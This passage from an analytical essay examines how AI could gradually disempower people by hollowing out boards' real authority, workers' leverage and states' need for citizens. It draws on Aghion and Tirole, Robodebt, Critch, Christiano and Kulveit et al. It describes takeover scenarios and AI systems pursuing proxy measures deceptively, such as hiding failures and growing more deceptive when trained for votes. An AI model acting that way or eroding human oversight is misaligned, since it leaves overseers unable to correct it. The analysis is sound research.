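Refusal also works badly for one person acting alone. A hospital can replace one midwife who refuses to help close the maternity ward, but it has to negotiate if all the midwives refuse. Each may privately oppose the closure but keep working because she expects the others to. A trade union can solve this problem, and so can an election, in which people can vote against a government without losing their wages. People's power to direct an institution therefore depends on having ways to act together as well as on the institution's need for them.

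The power to revise the rules has a similar weakness, because the people who write pay plans and laws respond to rewards of their own. People can still choose an institution's direction, as the shareholders did when they tied executives' pay to the long term, but they do so less often than their formal rights allow.

We can't tell from this what will happen when an institution can use machines instead of staff. If AI systems and robots could run the ward, the midwives and managers would lose their leverage. Patients could still sue and voters could still vote out the government, because neither power depends on working at the hospital. But they would need judges who could enforce a ruling against the company and a government that would leave office after losing an election.

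## How human direction becomes a formality

Suppose an AI system has compared the costs of a hospital's maternity ward with those of every alternative and drafted a motion to close it. The hospital's directors could keep the ward open by voting no, but they have forty motions to get through that afternoon, and the system has usually been right. They have formal authority over the ward, but whether they also have real authority depends on how well they understand what they are voting on.

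### Signing what one has not understood

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A principal decides which project to carry out, and an agent investigates the possibilities and recommends one. With probability E, the principal understands the choice and picks the project that is best for her, worth B. Otherwise she follows the agent's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the project he likes is usually worth something to her too.

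The agent understands the choice with probability e and recommends his own favourite, which suits the principal with probability α. In the simplest version, a project that does not suit her is worth nothing to her, and if neither of them understands the choice, nothing happens. The agent therefore settles a share (1 − E)e of all decisions, and the principal receives

EB + (1 − E)eαB

minus whatever it costs her to stay informed.

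Suppose the principal is a board, the agent is an AI system, B is 100 and e is 0.95. The numbers are illustrative, and the payoffs leave out the cost of staying informed.

| Chance that the board understands (E) | Decisions the AI system settles | Board's payoff if α = 0.9 | Board's payoff if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 38% | 94.2 | 79.0 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 89.9 | 63.3 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 86.2 | 50.1 |

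When the system's choices usually suit the board, the board loses only 8 points by understanding almost nothing. If the burden of reading and getting expert advice is greater than that loss, the board does better by not reading, even if its directors are neither lazy nor deceived. When the system's choices suit the board only half the time, it loses 29 points through the same inattention.

A better agent also gives the board less reason to follow the details. In the model, each extra unit of the board's own understanding is worth (1 − eα)B, where e is the share of decisions the agent understands. With α at 0.9, that value is 55 for a human department that understands half of its decisions and 14.5 for software that understands 95% of them. A board that replaced the department with the software would have about a quarter as much to gain from following the details.

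Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows α. A real board has to estimate it by comparing the system's recommendations with its own judgement in the cases it understands. Out of 100 decisions a year, a board with E at 0.6 could make about 57 comparisons, and a board with E at 0.05 about five. A system that suited the second board only half the time would still agree with it in at least four of those five cases in nearly one year out of five. The board might instead notice the problem in its accounts, but only if what it cares about shows up there.

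A principal may also have too many subordinates to study what each of them proposes. Urgency reduces checking too. In a version of the model where a product will soon be obsolete, every week of checking loses a week of sales, so the principal checks less or not at all.

Some of this neglect is useful when the subordinates are human. Aghion and Tirole show that people put more effort into finding good projects when their boss rarely overrules them, and that a firm should therefore give its managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. Software presumably does not put in less effort when a board rejects its plans, so the board has one less reason to leave it alone, though the need for speed is still a reason to do so.

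### Two companies and a faster rival

Suppose two companies use equally good AI systems, and each board can either review decisions (E = 0.6) or delegate them to the system, which acts at once (E = 0.05). On the figures above, with α at 0.9, reviewing is worth about 94 to a board and delegating about 86. Suppose also that a company that delegates takes business worth 20 points from a rival that waits for its board. Each cell gives the first company's payoff, then the second's.

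| | Second company reviews | Second company delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First company reviews | 94, 94 | 74, 106 |
| First company delegates | 106, 74 | 86, 86 |

If the second company reviews, the first gets 106 by delegating and 94 by reviewing. If the second delegates, the first gets 86 by delegating and 74 by reviewing. Delegating is better either way, and the same is true for the second company, so both delegate and get 86, when each would have got 94 if both had reviewed. A law that made both review would give each of them 94, which is one argument for rules that require a human director.

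The result depends on the system being good. If α fell to 0.5, checking would save a company 29 points and speed would gain it only 20, so each company would go back to reviewing, regardless of what the other did. Competition alone therefore does not push boards into handing decisions to a system that serves them badly.

Competition can push directors to stop reviewing an AI system's decisions if the system's mistakes don't lose the company any business. Suppose half of the system's decisions are bad for the company's nurses or its town, and the directors mind but the customers don't. The directors could still insist on reviewing every decision, but each year they would lose business to a rival that moves faster by skipping the review. Eventually, as in Alchian's account of survival, most of the remaining companies would be ones whose directors had not insisted on reviewing everything.

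### Where the argument comes from

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each replacement makes sense as a way to raise profit, but by the end the business no longer serves anyone's purposes.

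Alexander himself doubted that things would go so far, because companies sell to people, or to companies that sell to people, and a human investor provided the first money. He thought an economy could drift away from what its customers want only by accident, for example if a hundred layers of companies each served the next one slightly wrongly. If each layer preserved 99% of the purpose it received, about 37% would remain after a hundred layers. But errors can also cancel out, and a customer at the end of the chain can stop buying.

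In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which competition drives companies to hand management over to AI. They adopt a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions, then let it manage the staff directly, and companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that moves too fast for regulators to follow. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business. Directors stay on the boards, but they can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to live.

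Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one person wanders off, and it hardly matters who is in front. He retells his scenario with engineers automated before managers, then with banks that automate to keep up, and each version ends the same way. He infers that people would have to reduce the competitive pressure, because shutting down or correcting one company would not be enough.

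But speed does not explain why the companies' goals go wrong. A fully automated company could be as fast as its rivals and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. Critch's story also depends on a premise he mentions in passing, that the companies' real objectives are networks of parameters that nobody can read, shaped by whatever once made businesses productive.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gives a reason to expect this. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the one that works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants requires understanding the question, because no quick result shows which answer is right. AI makes trial and error far more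 powerful, so it helps more with goals that are easy to measure.

Institutions already rely on measures that stand in for what people want, such as profits for companies and reported crime for the police. Christiano expects the gap between these measures and what people want to widen as AI pursues the measures harder, until the police keep complaints down by hiding their failures and advisers convince investors that their money has changed the world. He thinks people will correct the measures for a while, but the corrections will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will hand those over to AI too. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he pictured a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains,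 which in Aghion and Tirole's terms means E would be close to zero for nearly everyone.

People have often corrected such measures. YouTube's recommendation system once favoured whatever viewers clicked on, and the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, replied to Christiano that a long decline of this kind would be unstable. He argued that if AI systems do roughly what people want, people will use them to fix the remaining problems, and if people have already lost the power to fix anything, they will soon lose control altogether. Christiano accepted that the decline might be brief. He also thought at the time that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

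These stories show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, uses a simulation to estimate its timing. In the simulation, governments that bypass human judgement lose the experts who could have exercised it. People keep their votes, but their capacity to contest decisions falls past recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. Nobody has tested the simulation against a real government, so these dates deserve little weight. The loss of expertise is more plausible. If a ministry's analysts leave, its minister needs more time and effort to understand any decision, so she will understand fewer of them.

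### Do people check what machines recommend?

Directors' attention matters partly because people don't always spot a machine's mistakes at a glance. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research on flying by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there.

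The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and also when they thought well of AI. Aghion and Tirole would predict the first result, since people check less when checking takes more effort.

Expertise does not remove the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when they were shown an explanation of the advice. This matters for boards because people often propose that AI systems explain their recommendations to those who approve them.

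Accepting a machine's advice can be sensible, so researchers need a way to distinguish bias from reasonable trust. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes one method, in which a person judges a case alone and then again with the machine's answer. She shows bias if she was right the first time but then switches to the machine's wrong answer. Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes this more common, which somewhat weakens the idea that urgency alone produces rubber-stamping.

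Many of the experiments also tested people who had little reason to care about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without it. Most of the nine either paid online workers to judge unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, or gave experts a task unlike their own work. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they first used a risk-scoring tool, then drifted back towards their old ones. People who have settled habits and are responsible for the outcome can ignore a machine's advice for years.

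Like the judge, a director is responsible for what she approves, but the judge sees a defendant and decides one case, while the director approves a budget that summarises thousands of decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who step in when something looks wrong, and people who set objectives and review overall results. Most directors are in the third group, but most of the experiments concern people who approve each decision.

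A human check sometimes adds nothing to accuracy. In two of the randomised trials that *AI Consilium* reviews, doctors working with an AI system did not reliably outperform the system alone. A hospital that cared only about correct diagnoses might reasonably stop paying for the human check. But the doctor and the software share the goal of a correct diagnosis, so α is high. A board and its software may have different goals, and a human check would then be worth having even if the software never made a factual error.

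### Robodebt

In its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government removed human checks on purpose. From 2015, it tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The software took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her average was A$500 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having under-reported her income and send her a demand for repayment unless she could prove otherwise. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, but now they left most of that work to the recipients.

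People directed this scheme, so the account often given, that officials trusted a computer too much, is only partly right. The software did simple arithmetic, as its designers intended. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Ministers wanted the savings, and senior officials wanted to deliver them. Automation let them run the scheme at a large scale without individual caseworkers slowing it down.

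Below them, however, formal authority had almost no practical effect. Officials in the department that issued the debts seldom examined the cases. A tribunal could cancel an individual debt, and from 2017 some of its members ruled that averaging did not prove that a debt existed, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. In late 2019 the government conceded in a federal court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later agreed to refund the money, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme and the people responsible for it. The courts restored control, but this took about four years, even though anyone could have checked the method with a calculator.

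### Letting a chatbot decide

Private citizens also approve what AI writes for them, even though no competitor is pressing them to go faster. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, had AI models classify the conversations to protect users' privacy. More than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

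The study counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. In one example, a woman wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she has an AI system write her comment to the planners. If the comment doesn't express her position, she has lost influence over the decision, even though she submitted the comment herself.

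Conversations with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. Typically the chatbot confirmed what the user suspected, for example that relatives and government agents were conspiring against him. Severe cases in which people handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. Some people asked dozens of times what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers word for word.

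Most of these figures measure a risk of harm. The researchers found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations, about 720 (0.048%) for false beliefs and about 270 (0.018%) for actions. Some users regretted messages the chatbot had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chatbot to say so.

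Users gave the riskier conversations more approval than average. This makes it less likely that dissatisfied customers will correct the problem, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. Among conversations that users chose to rate, riskier ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed over that period.

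The study has little direct bearing on companies. A purchasing manager who let Claude choose all her suppliers might well count as having a technical task rather than as surrendering a decision. The study is relevant to companies because of competition. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the quickest teams are the ones where the person sends whatever the AI system writes, more of the economy's work will serve aims that nobody on the team has thought about.

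### Liability, customers and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known reply to such forecasts in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around an invention before they gain much from it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In the meantime, they expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI, and they think a company that gives up control will usually regret it. For example, Uber and Cruise abandoned their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

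Liability can make reviewing the better choice for both companies. Suppose unreviewed decisions expose a company to 15 points of expected damages. Against a rival that reviews, delegating now yields 91 instead of 106, while reviewing yields 94. Against a rival that delegates, delegating yields 71 instead of 86, while reviewing yields 74. Any expected damages above 12 would have the same effect. Customers who leave after a bad experience impose a similar cost, as does an insurer that charges more when nobody reviews decisions.

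This works when a harmed person can identify the harm and trace it to a company, as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi can. The towns and nurses in the earlier example may have nothing to sue over, and Critch's automated companies escape the courts because they supply consumers with cheap and plentiful goods. Liability can even reward ignorance. Aghion and Tirole note that legal scholars increasingly wanted courts to hold directors and parent companies more responsible when they oversaw fewer activities, since they then had more real authority. Under that rule, a director who signed everything unread could argue that she should be held less responsible because she was too busy to be in control.

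Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, and so far the evidence favors Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since most American businesses still don't use AI. But slow adoption doesn't change the incentives, and a company that takes twenty years to hand its decisions to software has still handed them over. Narayanan and Kapoor have since stressed that "normal" does not mean harmless or trivial. *AI 2027*, by contrast, forecasts very rapid progress. In a joint statement in late 2025, the two sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. They differ mainly on how likely that is.

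Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people can control a system without reading each of its decisions. They can audit a sample, limit what the system may spend or access, and build in ways to shut it off. Aghion and Tirole's model allows for such control. If some projects would be disastrous and the principal cannot tell which, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent shows that it is not one of them. This gives her some control over a choice she does not understand, but only if she can verify the agent's evidence. An accountant could easily check an AI system's claim that its plan for a hospital pays every nurse at least the legal minimum, but the hospital's board could not check in the same way whether the town would regret losing its maternity ward under the plan.

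## What happens when firms and states need people's work less

A town could have some protection against a bad hospital plan even if nobody on the hospital's board understands the plan. As long as the hospital needs local nurses to work and local patients to pay, its directors have a reason to keep both groups reasonably content. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, considers what would happen if AI removed such reasons throughout society. Its argument has six steps.

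1. The economy, culture and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people's work and thought (implicit alignment).
3. AI will reduce their need for people, which will weaken both influences.
4. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
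5. They affect one another, so when one of them stops serving people, it can drag the others along.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of this argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. But institutions that need people do not always serve them, even when they invest in them. A cotton plantation could not run without its slaves, and this gave the planter a reason to guard them more closely. Work gives people leverage only if they can refuse to do it. Kulveit and colleagues also present public education as a response to the state's need for capable workers and soldiers. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

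The claim about harmful rewards has better support. A profit bonus can already lead a chief executive to give safety less priority, and El and Zou's models mostly became more deceptive when trained to win votes.

### Wages and consumer demand

Consumers buy about 70% of what the American economy produces, and most of them can afford to because they work. A café near an office sells what office workers like because they have wages to spend. If the office replaces its staff with software, the money that paid their wages goes to the office's owners and the software's supplier, and the café has to sell what they want or close.

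Suppose an economy has an income of $100. Workers receive $60 and spend 90% of it. Owners receive $40, spend 30% of it, and invest the rest, along with the workers' savings, in machines. Then AI triples the economy's income, but the workers' share falls from 60% to 20%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $100 | $300 |
| Workers' income | $60 | $60 |
| Workers' spending | $54 | $54 |
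| Owners' spending | $12 | $72 |
| Investment in machines | $34 | $174 |

Workers are no poorer than before, but they now account for 18% of all spending instead of 54%, so firms have less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. People may live better than they do today while their share of economic influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet even basic needs in a rich economy. That could happen here if the new machines needed so much land and electricity that housing, food and heating became more expensive. If workers had been spending $27 on these, a doubling of prices would use up their whole income, and a tripling would leave them unable to afford necessities.

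In this example, power moves from workers to owners, who are also human. For people in general to lose influence, owners would also have to stop deciding how the $174 is used. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen as AI systems choose more of the investments and suppliers, and do so too quickly for anyone to follow.

Wages may give little warning that people's work is becoming less needed. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. One plausible reason is that people are at first scarce in the jobs machines cannot yet do, but eventually there are more workers than such jobs. Expectations can also speed up the change. A student who thinks software will soon read X-rays may decide not to become a radiologist, and the resulting shortage gives hospitals another reason to buy the software.

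American workers' share of income has been falling. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a figure of around 60%, but that comes from an international dataset that counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay for their labour, while the 49.6% covers only employees.

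The paper also describes the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century, which now looks doubtful. The share for businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026).

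AI probably explains little of this decline in workers' share of income so far. S&P Global quotes James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, describing a shift over the past 25 years. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon thinks the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, points out that some of the income workers didn't receive went to the government rather than to companies.

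Demand also depends less on wages than it does in the café example. Consumer spending has stayed near 70% of output while pay has fallen to about half of income, because people also live on pensions, benefits, dividends and the profits of their own businesses. If income from those sources kept growing, firms would still have to please human customers after most people had stopped working.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

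States need people for money, for force and for administration. To take money first, suppose a state raises $70 billion a year from taxes on wages and $30 billion from taxes on profits. AI then takes over much of the work, so wage taxes fall to $20 billion and taxes on profits, mostly from AI, rise to $180 billion. The state also runs a schooling programme that costs $4 billion a year and raises wages, and therefore wage taxes, by a tenth. The programme adds $7 billion a year to wage taxes before AI takes over the work and $2 billion a year afterwards.

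| Billions of dollars a year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 70 | 20 |
| Taxes on profits | 30 | 180 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Wage taxes lost if a tenth of workers strike all year | 7 | 2 |
| Extra wage taxes from schooling, minus its cost | +3 | −2 |

AI gives this state more money to look after its people but less need to do so. Leaving aside any effect on profits, the strike used to cost the state 7% of its revenue and now costs 1%. Schooling no longer pays for itself, so the government needs some other reason to want educated citizens. But the programme is easier to afford, since it takes 2% of the new budget instead of 4% of the old one.

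The state would also have to listen to different people. If AI companies moved a tenth of their profits abroad, the state would lose $18 billion, so ministers would listen to the companies' owners. A state that owned the AI systems itself would not depend even on those owners.

Soldiers and police restrain a government because it recruits them from the population it governs. If it treats that population badly enough, they may overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse particular orders. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the Chinese government found other commanders who would. With autonomous weapons, it would not have needed them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance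 could let a government break up unrest before it became dangerous. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Xu did, but a government that wanted obedience would have no reason to buy such a system.

Officials have a less visible influence through how they apply the law to particular people. An official who thinks a family deserves another week before eviction can often give it to them. The same discretion allows officials to take bribes or favour their friends, so replacing them with AI might well make government more honest. Kulveit and colleagues expect lower crime, less petty corruption and better public services in a state that has partly replaced its officials with AI. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. If the law became too complicated for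 people to understand without AI, citizens would find it harder to object to decisions and officials to explain them.

### Do oil states show what would happen?

Nobody has observed a modern state that can do without its people. The closest comparison is the *rentier state*, which taxes its people little and gets most of its money from outside income such as oil revenue. Oil production employs few people, so a government that controls the oil can raise a lot of money with little help from its citizens. If implicit alignment matters, we would expect such governments to be less accountable to their people.

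Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Most of the states that relied heavily on oil were in the Middle East, where almost every government was authoritarian anyway, so he allowed for other influences such as religion and looked at oil exporters elsewhere. He found that oil and mineral wealth tended to make states less democratic, and some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. They can also spend more on internal security. Growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that usually promote democracy.

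The first of these explanations is closest to the argument about AI, and historians disagree about it. After the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchants. In Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for representation in the 1980s. But John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, saw little evidence that taxation had ever led people in the Middle East to demand democracy, though heavy taxes had caused revolts there.

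Comparing countries can mislead, because countries with oil differ from others in many ways. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil or mineral wealth held back democracy. They also concluded that at least 45 of 53 states that relied on natural resources had benefited or been unaffected, since most had eventually become more democratic.

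*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money began to reach the state. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of oil per person, and five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

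Andersen and Ross also explain what is wrong with the count of 53 states. The oil states did become more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further in that direction. Oil may therefore have slowed the change, just as a harmful drug may slow a patient's recovery without preventing it.

Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but he and Andersen used their opponents' data and methods. The timing also fits the theory well, since oil made little difference to democracy while foreign companies kept the profits and a large difference once governments had them. Something else could still have caused the change, because after 1980 military rule also ended in much of Latin America and communism collapsed in Eastern Europe. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American countries with oil have been more democratic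 on average than their neighbours.

Andersen and Ross's result concerns authoritarian countries that might have become democratic, so it is weaker evidence about what this kind of money does to an existing democracy. Norway's fuel exports equalled 13% of its economy in 1995, and Norway remained democratic. A democracy that grew rich from AI might resemble Norway more than Saudi Arabia, at least while elections, courts and a free press still worked.

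AI could also make a government less dependent on its people than oil has. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, and their heavy spending to keep citizens quiet suggests that they still fear them. Citizens of the richest Gulf states live comfortably with little say in government, so their situation is a fair example of relative disempowerment, but it offers little evidence of how a government would treat people it neither needed nor feared.

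### How one institution can weaken another

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, meaning a society's beliefs, habits, art and media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now also write and recommend things. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and wrote moody, hostile replies. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the story entered the text that developers use to train new models. A later Meta model would act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so it is only weak evidence that a culture could do without them.

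Relative disempowerment in culture might look quite positive. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence over the states around them.

If the economy stops serving people, the state might step in. In the earlier example, it could use its $180 billion from profits to pay everyone an income. But people who once paid for the state would now depend on it, and a government could threaten to stop the payments of anyone who protested. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because a problem in the economy has become a reason to worry about the state. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and opinions, as tobacco companies did for decades.

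Institutions can also correct one another. Public anger about smoking eventually led to taxes and advertising bans, despite the tobacco industry's money. Kulveit and colleagues show that institutions can weaken one another, but not that this will usually outweigh the correction. Jedlička's criticism that forecasts of gradual decline leave out people's reactions applies most clearly here.

### If people own the machines

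People who lost their wages could still own the companies. If human shareholders owned every AI company, humanity could live on the profits and decide how to spend them.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) argues from the history of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Industrialists who had started with much less overtook them within a century or two, even though factories and railways needed large investments that the landowners seemed well placed to make.

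Millidge attributes this partly to landowners' ignorance. They knew what a field could produce and could charge tenant farmers nearly all of the surplus, but they did not know what a factory on the same field could earn, so industrialists kept more of the profit. Growth also came mainly from new firms, which existing owners could not easily buy into. Even today, nobody can buy a share of every start-up. Human investors might know just as little about what AI systems could earn, and the systems could build up capital from the earnings investors failed to claim.

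If people's share of all wealth shrank by 1% in every round of investment, it would fall by half in 69 rounds. But if total wealth doubled each round, people's wealth would still grow by 98% per round. Millidge accepts that people would probably live better than they do now, at least for a long while.

But the aristocrats lost to other people. Humanity could lose in the same way only if AI systems held wealth themselves or controlled it for their own purposes. Millidge assumes that such independent systems will exist, although he also sees little direct commercial reason to build them when companies could build systems that do what people want. If no such systems exist, any wealth that one investor fails to claim goes to another person.

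His point about control is harder to answer. Someone who owns a small part of thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them and knows much less about them than their managers do. If Ciepley is right about the law, shareholders already cannot give a board orders. If AI systems ran the companies, human owners might collect dividends for decades without affecting what the companies did.

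Ownership is also unequal. Knightley notes that the gains increasingly go to company profits and to high-income households that own shares. Human ownership of AI companies would not help people without shares unless a government taxed the owners and redistributed the money.

Some people would not mind losing control if they lived well. A LessWrong commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agreed that disempowerment was probably inevitable but denied that a peaceful version had to be bad. But Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards goals they choose, even if nobody's life became worse.

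### Voting without working

Governments already look after many people whose work they do not need. Pensioners cannot strike, and most pay little tax on wages, yet ministers protect their pensions because pensioners vote. Votes might also be enough to protect everyone else if their work were needed less.

Pensioners can vote without working, but the state they vote in still depends on other people's work. A minister who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying her if she stayed. If AI systems did their work, whether an election result took effect would depend on whom those systems obeyed. A legislature could require them to obey only a lawfully elected government, but it would have to do so while it could still enforce the requirement. AI could also influence how people vote, though experiments so far suggest that rival campaigns would cancel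 out much of the effect.

Voters could act earlier, for instance by supporting taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues propose something like this, along with rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they regard such measures mostly as stopgaps. Each measure gives up some of the wealth that AI could produce, so companies have a reason to evade it. Countries that adopt it may also fall behind those that don't, which makes international agreement important.

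### AI systems on people's side

If AI systems do what their users want, they might warn people that they are losing influence and help them keep it. A tenant with an excellent AI lawyer could challenge an unfair eviction that he would once have accepted.

The landlord could have an AI lawyer too, and probably a better one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system faithful to its user is not enough, because society can drift away from what people want even while every system does what its user asks. A warning may not help either, since both boards in the earlier example of two companies competing to delegate would have delegated even if warned.

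Those companies lacked an agreement that both could trust, and AI might help people reach one. It could find terms that both sides would accept and check that each side kept to them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend work on AI delegates that represent people and on tools for collective bargaining. Faithful AI systems would therefore protect people better if people used them to cooperate than if each person used one only to compete.

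### Is the forecast specific enough to test?

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no date by which people would lose influence and no threshold beyond which they could not recover it. It does quote a forecast by Andrew Critch, who described the "production web" of automated companies. He sees a 50% chance that, after someone builds human-level AI, humanity will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, though these estimates are his own judgement.

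Sahoo tries to make the mechanism more precise with a simulation in which governments concentrate on visible crises, using up the money and analysts they need to prevent less visible ones. Once their expertise falls below a threshold, they can rebuild it only by spending money that would bring quicker results if spent on AI. He proposes protected budgets for institutions that plan far ahead, and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions even where AI would be faster, so that they keep the ability to do so. But the simulation assumes the threshold, so it cannot show whether a real ministry that had lost its analysts could hire new ones.

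Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from that of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems. These would be better indicators than the labour share, which shows how much of the economy's income goes to workers but not how much anyone depends on their work. Air traffic controllers' pay is a tiny part of the price of a ticket, but airlines cannot fly unless someone does their job. When American controllers went on strike in 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 and kept many flights going with supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work. The controllers had leverage only as long as nobody else could do the job. People in general might likewise keep most of their leverage while machines took over job after job, then lose it quickly once machines could do the last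 few essential ones.

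## Trials of AI in charge of businesses and public functions

AI would have to take over management, among other jobs, before organisations could run without people. Since 2025, AI companies have let their systems run shops, a café and simulated vending machines, and the Albanian government has given an AI system the title of minister.

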